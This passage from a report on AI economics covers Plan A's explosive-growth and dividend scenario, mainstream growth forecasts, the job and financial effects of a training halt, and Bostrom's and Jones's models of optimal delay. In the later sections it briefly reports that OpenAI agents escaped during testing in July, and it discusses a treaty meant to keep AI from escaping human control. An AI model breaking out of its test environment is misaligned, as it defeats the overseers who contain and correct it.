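The calculation assumes that an AI worker can do whatever a human worker does. If even a few necessary tasks still need people, growth could stop much sooner.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can speed up research, also applies to the whole economy. If AI did nine-tenths of the work behind every product and nothing could replace the rest, output could rise at most tenfold, even with everyone working on the last tenth. For output to rise 200-fold, AI and robots would have to take over all but 0.5% of today's work. Real firms can partly rearrange their work around a shortage, so the limit would be less strict, but very large gains would still depend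 heavily on automating the last few tasks.

Economists call these tasks weak links. In a model that the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti built around them, AI and automation make output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. That objection is fair if future AI, unlike past automation, can do the weak-link tasks as well.

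Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, models an economy in which compute keeps growing. As it grows, the economy automates all the work that could become a bottleneck, though people may keep some supplementary work that growth doesn't depend on. Output then grows in line with compute. This result is about the long run and has no date attached, so it fits both Plan A's date of 2032 and a much later one.

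It also implies that a person's pay would tend towards the value of the compute needed to do the same job, and that labour's share of national income would tend towards zero. Workers could keep their current pay while this happened. If wages make up 60% of income and stay the same while the economy grows 200-fold, their share falls to 0.3%. Workers would be no poorer than before, but much poorer than anyone who owned chips.

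Limiting compute through permits should protect wages to some extent, because compute becomes scarcer and more expensive and hiring a person remains worthwhile for longer. A slowdown that allowed better models but restricted the number of chips might protect wages more than one that restricted better models but allowed more chips.

#### Power stations, land and permission

The physical economy would also struggle to keep up. A gigawatt data centre currently takes about two years to build. If capacity doubled once a year, it would quadruple in that time, so companies would always need three times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If it doubled twice a year, they would need 15 times as much. Robots could shorten the building time, but companies would first have to build the robots.

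Energy use would rise 200-fold along with output unless each unit of output took less energy. AI services might need much less energy per unit, but robots, mines and factories probably would not. Each new site also needs land and official permission, and keeping growth inside special zones could make permission easier to get within them but impossible to get elsewhere.

Office workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so without the dividend, companies could have too few customers. If people receive the dividend, they may spend much of their money on things they want other people to make or do. Kokotajlo accepts that many such jobs would survive, because some buyers prefer a handmade object to a factory-made one. The low employment figures may also partly reflect choice, since few people would keep a job they disliked if they received $1 million a year without it.

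#### Critics and replies

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) suggests that one plainly absurd premise is enough to discredit a whole scenario, and he sees Plan A's economics as roughly that kind of premise. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis considers 50% growth in a single year close to science fantasy and points out that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. He also doubts that people would accept the scenario's collapse in employment.

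Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticises the plan more broadly in comments the group reprints in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He thinks the group is wrong to expect AI to spread through society extremely fast and growth to explode very soon. He also disputes that all the profits would go to AI companies, and that governments could force those companies to share their technology without affecting the profits. This last objection is the most serious for the dividend. If permit fees took most of what AI earned, companies would have much less reason to build the data centres and robots whose earnings were supposed to fund the fees.

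Zvi finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and argues that the case for Plan A holds even if growth is much slower. He also quotes Andy Masley, an early reviewer, who had trouble finding flaws in the group's conclusions once he accepted its assumptions. Masley has no opinion on one of those assumptions, that AI can easily replace human work.

Zvi is right about the treaty, since loss of control would be just as dangerous in a world with 5% growth. He is less convincing about household incomes, because the dividend comes from permit fees, which are small if growth is slow. Growth of 50% in 2032 looks too early even if the mechanism is sound, since it requires AI to do nearly every desk job, robots to follow quickly, and construction, energy and regulation to keep pace.

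### What economic forecasts say

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth vary widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects them in one table. The International Monetary Fund expects 0.2 percentage points, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects 0.4 to 1.3. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects 0.15, although it counts 40% of labour income as exposed to automation.

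Epoch AI's estimate is far higher, at 30% a year. It comes from *GATE* (2025), a model that combines economics with an account of how compute and better algorithms make AI more capable. More capable AI automates more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Mainstream models mostly leave out this loop.

The next table applies each estimate for ten years. It includes Plan A's average for the 2030s and an older estimate of about 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs.

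| Forecast | Added to growth each year | Extra output after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| International Monetary Fund | 0.2 points | 2% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points | 4% to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 points | 16% |
| *GATE* | About 30 points | About 14-fold |
| Plan A | About 70 points | About 200-fold |

*GATE* also gives a reason to doubt its own timing. In its model, the ideal investment in compute for 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. Cunningham describes 10% of world output as a 50-fold increase, which implies that actual investment was about 0.2%, roughly a hundredth of the ideal. Investors were either missing a very large opportunity or had good reasons to expect lower returns than the model does. Both may be partly true, because investment in AI has risen quickly since then.

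#### Forecasts for slower and faster AI

Several of these forecasts compare different speeds of AI progress. These comparisons are the closest available evidence on how a slowdown would affect work and income, although none of the forecasts describes a treaty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how that would affect the US economy. They gave a 47% chance that the world would most resemble a "moderate progress" scenario. In that scenario, AI can run research laboratories with some supervision, finish coding tasks that take a person five days, write high-quality novels and handle complex business roles, while robots can navigate a home and do basic tasks. Many of the economists expect very capable AI but not Plan A's kind of economy, so much of the disagreement must be about economics.

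The economists also estimated that, if progress were rapid, job retraining would bring about 2.76 million more people into the workforce, or 1% of adults, and raise growth by 0.2 percentage points. In Plan A, employment falls from 52% to 17% in five years, or by about 19 million people a year. Retraining on that scale would offset around seven weeks of the decline. It is a reasonable policy for the changes most of the economists expect, but it would make little difference in Plan A.

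Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher by then, which the company says is well beyond mainstream estimates and closer to the literature on human-level AI. That is about 7% a year over four years. *Plan A* forecasts more growth than this in 2032 alone.

By contrast, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, assumes that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade. Even if the effect were five times as large and lasted 30 years, productivity would be only about 16% higher than without AI. How workers fared would then depend mostly on how the gains were divided between wages and profits.

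The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a planning exercise for officials, describes its scenarios without giving growth rates. In "Transformation Economy", AI keeps improving without taking off, but it still pushes people out of most tasks. Many lose their jobs, and the profits mostly go overseas. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Growth is substantial, but job losses are again widespread, and countries neglect safety because they are racing each other.

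These two scenarios, the most relevant to a slowdown, suggest that preventing a runaway acceleration would not by itself protect jobs, because AI can replace many workers without improving explosively. A country could even suffer most of the job losses and receive little of the money. This is less likely if people who lose their jobs can move to the weak-link tasks, where they would be in demand. But a laid-off bookkeeper may not be able to become an electrician or a nurse, and a country whose AI comes from abroad can't easily tax the profits.

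The gains from AI limit how large any dividend could be. If AI raised US output by 32%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and the government collected the entire gain and paid it out equally, each adult would receive about $35,000 a year at today's output. That is less than the first payment in Plan A. Under the budget office's assumption, the gain after ten years would be worth about $1,100 per adult.

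A forecast for "moderate progress" should not be used as a forecast for a negotiated slowdown. AI might progress moderately because researchers run out of good ideas, in which case companies would probably buy fewer chips. Under Plan A, companies would know how to progress faster and would be building chips very quickly. AI under the treaty could therefore be as good as in the moderate scenario but run in many more copies, leading to more growth and more people out of work.

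### One office worker, aged 40

Under Plan A, an American office worker who is 40 in 2026 sees the first big changes at age 46, when the economy grows by half in a year and a $45,000 dividend arrives. At 47, about half of American adults still have jobs, though office workers probably do worse than average because AI takes over desk work before robots take over physical work. At 49, AI matches the best people in nearly every profession, and the dividend reaches about $1 million. By age 52, at most about one adult in six has a job, and superintelligence arrives when the worker is 54.

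The group expects that without a slowdown, AI would match top experts in late 2030, when the worker is 44, and superintelligence would follow within months. For an office worker, the most concrete effect of Plan A is therefore about five extra years before AI can do the job as well as anyone. Plan A would also have the dividend in place before most of the jobs had gone, an arrangement the racing scenario doesn't include.

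If Jones and Tonetti are right, the worker reaches 54 in an economy that is 4% larger. If the worker's pay rose in proportion, it would be 4% higher, and a slowdown could cost them only part of that increase. The worker might still lose their job, because some occupations can shrink quickly even when the economy as a whole changes slowly.

How bad it is to lose work depends on who gets the income and the free time. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours. A society could also take the free time as longer childhoods, longer retirements or more holidays. If Americans shared the jobs left in 2036–37 among everyone who was working in 2033, each would work about six hours a week. The remaining jobs might need particular skills, which would make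 them harder to share. If hourly pay fell with the cost of compute, six hours' pay would not support anyone without the dividend.

### People outside the United States and China

Plan A would pay people outside the United States much less. The US government would pay the roughly 4 billion adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year at first and $9,000 to $10,000 by 2035, according to Benzinga and Hamamoto. China would get nothing from this fund because it would be having its own AI boom.

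An extra $1,200 a year could at least double the incomes of the world's poorest people, and $9,000 would be life-changing. But the gap between them and Americans would grow. An American adult's dividend would be about 38 times as large as a foreigner's at the start and about 110 times as large in 2035. The group calls the foreign payments "a concession to political reality" and doesn't consider them fair.

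Countries would also receive shares of the chips and robots: 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. Most of that 45% would go to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make semiconductors, such as Britain, France, Germany, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A country with none of these has little to bargain with, and its people would depend largely on a payment that American voters could cancel.

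In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that governments should start planning now for a global dividend system to share AI wealth that might otherwise stay concentrated in a few places. Poor countries have the most bargaining power while AI companies still need their customers, workers or minerals. A slowdown would give these countries longer to negotiate, though it would not give richer countries much reason to agree.

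### Wealth without economic power

Even Americans with incomes of $1 million a year might not be secure. Kokotajlo himself explains that citizens' political power comes partly from their votes, but also from their money, their ability to move abroad, and the fact that the economy and the armed forces need them. If AIs did nearly all the work, people would become "mouths to feed", and governments would have much less reason to care about them.

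Plan A's open research and many competing AI companies would make it harder for one company or president to seize power, but they would not give citizens a way to make the government keep paying their dividend. People who live on a dividend have no work to withhold, so they cannot strike against a policy as workers can.

Owning an asset might be safer than receiving a government payment. Sam Altman has proposed giving people a small share of the wealth AI generates, which he calls universal basic capital, and Benzinga mentions a report that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. A government can cancel a payment in a single budget, but taking property from 276 million people would probably meet more resistance from the courts and other owners. However, 5% of one company is tiny compared with a dividend that costs well over half of national output, and legal ownership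 protects people only as long as whoever controls the AIs and the police obeys the courts.

A slowdown could give people more time to bargain while they still have leverage. In the scenario, the dividend starts while about half of American adults still have jobs, so they can strike, withhold taxes and hurt the economy by leaving. By the late 2030s, most of them no longer can. People who want shares in AI companies, a constitutional right to the dividend or limits on police and army use of AI would have to secure them during those few years.

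## Work, income and daily life under a halt

Under a halt, AI would never become capable enough to replace most workers or to fund Plan A's dividend, so most people would go on working for a living. The other effects would depend on what the halt covered. A training-only halt, as in the draft treaty and Plan S, would forbid new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones. A wider halt would also reduce the use of existing models, either because governments dismantled the chips or because they decided the models were too dangerous to leave running.

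### Twenty years with the same models

The hope that ordinary people would lose little under a training-only halt depends on Kokotajlo's guess that AI frozen at today's level would still bring a change on the scale of the internet within 20 years. He told 80,000 Hours that those years would look "extremely cyberpunk" as people built new software and businesses around existing models.

Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, credits the internet with part of the productivity boom that began in the 1990s, because it helped companies reorganise supply chains and find customers and workers. From 1995 to 2004, US output per hour grew roughly 1.5 percentage points a year faster than in the two decades before. If the internet had caused all of the extra growth, it would have made workers about 14% more productive, or 0.7 points a year when spread over 20 years. Output per hour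 leaves out some benefits to consumers, such as the convenience of online shopping. On this measure, Kokotajlo expects about as much from frozen AI as the OECD expects from AI that keeps improving, and over three times as much as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does.

So far the gains from AI are hard to find. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence mostly in June, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find small effects on jobs and productivity, and think productivity growth picked up mainly for reasons that predate generative AI. But a Stanford economist thinks the gains have begun, according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The cautious view seems safer, because Furman (2026),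 in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, also calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Kokotajlo could still be right despite the small effects so far, because if most firms barely use AI, most of the benefit from existing models may be yet to come. At Anthropic, where staff know the tools well, Claude already leads about a quarter of the research. Few ordinary firms can be close to that. The comparison exaggerates the unused potential, though, because models are better at software than at most other work.

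Using that potential would take a long time. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not transform American factories on a large scale until after 1914–17. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, explains that manufacturers had designed their factories around large central engines, which drove the machines through belts. Electricity allowed a different kind of factory, but only if owners redesigned the old one. AI should spread faster, since a firm can subscribe in an afternoon, but deciding who does what afterwards can take years. A halt might even help firms reorganise, because a manager who expects a much better model in a few months has a reason to wait.

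The comparison with electricity and the internet overstates frozen AI's potential in one way. Carollo and colleagues define a general-purpose technology partly by continued improvement in the technology itself, and a halt would end most of that improvement. If engineers had frozen the internet in 1996, people would still have slow dial-up connections and no smartphones. Tractors, which Rinehart also discusses, were at first useful for only a few kinds of farm work and spread more widely as engineers made them more versatile. Developers could improve the software around a frozen model, but that probably wouldn't make the model reliable at work it does badly today.

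Kokotajlo's guess is therefore plausible for software and office work, but more doubtful for the whole economy. It also depends on when the halt begins, and models have improved since he spoke in July.

### Which jobs would change

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will over time improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs worldwide (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A training-only halt would probably lower that number, but existing models would still put many jobs at risk. The table is a rough judgement based on what those models do well.

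| Work | Under a training-only halt | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine coding, customer support, translation, bookkeeping | Still at risk | Existing models can do much of it |
| Entry-level office jobs | Still at risk | Firms can give many beginners' tasks to AI |
| Driving | Still at risk | The draft treaty exempts self-driving cars |
| Senior professional work | Changed but mostly safe | Models are still weaker at long projects and judgement |
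| Nursing, plumbing, electrical work | Mostly safe | Capable general-purpose robots would probably need better AI |

Carollo and colleagues see some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. The effect on beginners is hard to separate from that of a weak job market. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that US job creation was near zero over the previous year, but so was growth in the labour force.

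Slow change is easier on people who already have jobs. If existing AI could eventually do 30% of the work in an office, and the amount of work stayed the same, a firm that took 15 years to reorganise would need about 2.4% fewer staff each year. Most firms could manage that by not replacing everyone who retired or left. The office worker who is 40 in 2026 could then stay until 55, several years after most jobs have gone in Plan A. Young people looking for a first office job would be hurt more, because there would be fewer openings.

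### Prices and access when no better model arrives

Customers would probably get more AI for their money. If Larsen and Dean's example company moved all its capability-research chips to serving customers under a halt, those customers would have 4.4 times as much computing power without anyone building a new data centre. Governments might also allow companies to release finished models they had kept to themselves, so the public could get one last improvement.

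Other products could get cheaper too. According to the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), demand from AI companies has pushed up the price of memory chips, and manufacturers are passing the cost on to buyers of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues think such price rises have increased overall US inflation. A halt would reduce this pressure on prices, at least until customers needed more chips.

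The main threat to low prices is a lack of competition. Under the draft treaty, no new company could train a model above the limit, so companies that already had frontier models would be protected from newcomers. Models that anyone can download would hold prices down, but they are not yet widely used. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used such models. Governments might have to regulate prices, as they often do for electricity and water.

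### The financial shock

A halt would interrupt one of the largest investment booms in US history. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of US data-centre investment from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways took. The paper expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that exceeds the cash their operations bring in, so they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans.

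The effect on the US economy may be smaller than these sums suggest. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data-centre construction and equipment have raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in AI shares brings his estimate to about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year ($730 per adult). The first figure is small because he assumes that companies import about 75% of what the extra spending buys.

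If both booms ended, growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the next year and by a quarter of a point in the year after, according to the model. The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in 2027, so this alone would not cause a recession. Interest rates would also fall, which would help housebuilders.

The estimate is probably more reliable for a gradual halt than for a sudden one. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small effects and has important limitations in representing the financial system, where a sudden halt could do much of its damage.

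#### Lost savings and lost income

Many people own AI shares without having chosen them. Marketplace's *Got a 401(k)?* (2026) reports that seven large technology companies make up a third of the S&P 500, an index of big US companies that many retirement funds track. If those seven lost half their value and every other share held steady, the index would fall by about 17%, and someone with $150,000 in a fund that tracks it would lose about $25,000. AI shares can fall by almost half without a halt. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares dropped 47% this autumn.

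John also reports that US state and local pension funds hold at least $578 billion in AI-related shares. If these shares all fell as far as Nvidia's did, the funds would lose about $270 billion. Public pension funds usually owe retired teachers and police officers a fixed amount, so taxpayers would have to cover much of the gap. People with a 401(k), a workplace savings account, would bear their own losses.

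If a halt kept a $60,000 salary 2% lower than it would otherwise have been, the worker would lose $1,200 a year. It would take about 21 years for that to equal a single $25,000 loss of savings. A young worker with no savings would lose nothing when shares fell, but could miss decades of higher pay. A retired person might lose savings but no pay.

The lasting loss of income is much harder to estimate. Under mainstream forecasts, the average worker would miss out on at most a modest pay rise, and the AI that already existed would still provide some of it. If growth would otherwise be explosive, as Epoch AI's *GATE* model predicts, people would lose most of the income they could have had.

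People also spend less when their shares fall in value, which affects people who own no shares. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that US households spend about 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. The table applies this estimate to falls of different sizes.

| Fall in share wealth | Fall in yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
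| $3 trillion | $81 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | $270 billion | 0.8% |
| $20 trillion | $540 billion | 1.6% |

A $20 trillion fall would therefore offset most of a normal year's growth even before companies cut investment. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) projected historically large declines in spending if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. They also found that spending now responds more strongly to share prices than it used to. According to Econbrowser, a disorderly fall would make people more uncertain, which would reduce spending further.

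#### Sudden or announced

Debt could make a sudden halt much worse. The IMF has warned that losses in the AI sector could spread through the financial system. The Tom's Hardware article *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* puts circular orders, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another, at $1.4 trillion across 14 deals. If one company could no longer pay, its suppliers and their lenders would be in trouble too.

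Other countries would lose the exports that Americans stopped buying. South Korea's exports were over 80% higher in September than a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). The article describes an IMF scenario in which the AI boom collapses and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF does not say how likely this is, and in its scenario disappointing technology or profits cause the collapse, not a treaty. The IMF also warns that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack, could destroy investors' confidence, so continuing to build AI has financial risks too.

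Advance notice of a halt would give builders time to cancel projects and lenders time to get their money back. Share prices would still fall, because investors would sell as soon as they believed the announcement. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computer equipment. If that equipment loses its value evenly over five years and has no other use, closing a new campus without warning would waste about $27 billion of equipment, compared with about $5.5 billion if the campus closed after four years.

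Under a training-only halt, most campuses could switch to serving customers. If demand doubled every year, customers would fill the spare capacity in the earlier example in about two years, and companies would then have a reason to build again. A halt with a long notice period would be easiest on investors, but it might also be the most dangerous kind, because it would encourage companies to train the most powerful models they could before the deadline.

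These losses are also a reason to doubt that governments would impose a halt. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that any regulation that might reduce the value of big technology companies is politically difficult because so many Americans have their retirement savings invested in them.

### What a halt would postpone

Scientists would keep the advances AI has already contributed if a halt took effect. Carollo and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Under a training-only halt, scientists could keep using existing models to look for similar results, but they would have to wait for discoveries that require better models.

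Biology might lose less than mathematics. The draft treaty makes exceptions for safe, specialised AI, so researchers might be able to build successors to AlphaFold, which is a specialised system. The Navier–Stokes solution, by contrast, came from a company whose frontier models the treaty would freeze.

Neither result is a medical treatment. Knowing a protein's shape can help researchers design a drug, but they still have to test it on people, and developing a drug often takes a decade or more. A halt beginning now would therefore change few of the treatments available in the early 2030s. The harm to patients would grow later, as they went without drugs that better AI would have helped discover. A ten-year halt would delay some of these drugs by up to ten years, and others by less because people using existing AI would still find them.

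A halt would also postpone the harms that require more capable AI. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to prevent AI from escaping human control, but they also expect it to reduce the danger of mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between countries. Most workers would notice the delay in mass unemployment more easily than any delay in science, because they would still have a salary.

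Existing models would remain dangerous, as OpenAI's escaped agents showed in July, but defenders could catch up in some areas. Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack computer systems that nobody has secured yet. If attackers' models stopped improving, engineers could keep fixing weaknesses without facing a more capable attacker every few months. The extra time would help less with biological weapons, because defences against them may be much harder to build.

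### If people had to use less AI

The draft treaty is meant to preserve the AI services people already have. Access to AI infrastructure would even be offered as an incentive for other countries to join. Inspections might still make some services worse until engineers had built tamper-resistant controls into the chips.

Existing models can stay in use only if they are safe enough. They already do so much AI research that governments might have to control their use from the start of a halt, which would require more intrusive inspections.

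Governments would probably begin by restricting agents that can do AI research or hack computers, and many software developers would lose their best tools. If that were not enough, governments could withdraw the most capable models. People would then have to write, translate, study and look up medical information with weaker AI or none. Dismantling AI chips would eventually remove most AI services, although older programs that run on a phone or laptop could still work.

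The firms that had adopted AI most fully would suffer most. A company that had replaced half its support staff would have to hire and train people again, and a software company might own a lot of code that none of its employees had written. Most firms use AI so little today that they could return to their old methods fairly easily. In ten years, many more might have dismissed the people who knew those methods. Cutting back AI use in 2036 would therefore be much more disruptive than in 2027. Some translators and support workers would get their jobs back, but their employers would have higher costs and customers would probably pay more.

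The financial losses would also be larger than under a training-only halt. Data centres could not earn money by switching from research to serving customers, so their owners would struggle to repay their loans. Furman's estimate of half a percentage point would be a poor guide here, because his simulation removes the boom and the gains in AI shares but keeps the AI services that businesses already use.

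Restrictions would affect some people more than others. Governments can make a company switch off its chatbot, but they cannot easily delete every downloaded copy of a model. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which is enough to run many such models. A criminal with a downloaded model could keep using it, while a hospital or small business that relied on a commercial service might have no replacement.

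## Whether people alive today would gain from delay

A delay in AI could lead to more deaths if it postponed new drugs. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease and old age. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. But an AI catastrophe would kill or disempower those same people.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but might die first. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas people who don't build superintelligence will still die of something else.

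### What a year of waiting costs

Each year, 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die, or 0.76%. Suppose AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, unless it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone. A year's delay would then save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.24%. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because the people who die during the delay might otherwise have been killed by AI.

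| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI prevents all deaths at once | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.076 points |
| Benefits spread evenly over 20 years | 0.76 points, or 0.57 if later deaths count for less |
| Each cure adds 10 years of life, and a catastrophe takes 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI stops ageing, so everyone could live for centuries | 0.76 points |
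| Only a 20-year-old's own survival counts | 0.05 to 0.08 points |
| Only an 80-year-old's own survival counts | About 5 points |

If cures took 20 years to spread, a one-year delay would still lead to about 62 million additional deaths, divided evenly over those 20 years. The threshold falls to 0.57 points for someone who discounts later deaths by 3% a year. It would also fall if slow steps such as drug trials could go ahead during the delay.

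Counting years of life favours waiting if AI only cures diseases, because most people who die in a given year are old and would gain fewer years from a cure than the average person would lose in a catastrophe. If AI also stopped ageing, old and young people would have the same number of years to gain or lose, and the threshold would return to 0.76 points.

Whether someone would gain from delay depends most on their age. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08% for people in their early twenties and roughly 5% for people aged 80. The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay is therefore about 70 times larger for an 80-year-old than for a 20-year-old, if each thinks only of their own survival. But few people think only of themselves. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want faster progress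 for their grandparents' sake, and he guesses that the two roughly cancel out.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

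(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

This kind of average can justify gambles that most people would refuse. At a 96% risk, people would very probably die at once in exchange for a small chance of living for centuries. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Governments can also wait, an option his next model includes.

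In that model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of his results. Safety progress of 10% means that the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

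| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and often pointless if it is very slow. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

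However, these results depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which he derives from 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. His figure makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are. With the actual rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years, or about nine if the death rate rises to 1% as today's population ages. On Bostrom's assumptions about safety progress, a delay of around a decade would then be reasonable.

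His more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to study. In one scenario, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. When he adds imperfect safety tests, the best policy has no fixed date and depends on the test results.

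Bostrom advises developers to reach a very capable system quickly and pause before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He agrees with Amodei and the AI Futures Project that time is worth more late in the process, but he argues against slowing down before then. He also assumes that the danger begins at launch. OpenAI's agents broke out in July during testing, so a capable system can be dangerous before anyone deploys it.

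### Jones's case that medicine matters more than money

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Chad Jones works out how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, far more than in the weak-link model he helped build, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. In his model, society should keep using AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. The multiple rises as people get richer, because a fourth television adds little to a comfortable life, while another year of that life becomes more valuable.

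The result depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If its value falls slowly, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If its value falls faster, which Jones represents with a risk-aversion value of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all.

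In his second model the whole risk comes at the start, and AI may also lower the death rate.

| What AI brings | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

The case for hurrying AI depends mainly on medicine, because people alive today would have reason to accept a lot of risk to halve the death rate, but little risk even for infinite wealth. This is because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does.

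A one-year delay could also benefit people alive today, even if it lowered their risk of death only slightly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If AI would eventually add $1,100 a year to each adult's income, as the Congressional Budget Office's assumption implies, a year's delay would be worth the lost income if it lowered the risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points. With the $35,000 gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario, it would have to lower the risk by 0.35 points.

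Like Bostrom's first model, Jones's models leave out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until research can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones's later paper also suggests a way to reduce risk without delaying AI. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer was worthwhile, even for people who cared nothing about future generations.

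### Other dangers during a long delay

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a long delay would also leave more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates, worsening politics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). None of these worries him much over five years, but the danger grows with time, so he concludes that a delay should last "decades and not centuries".

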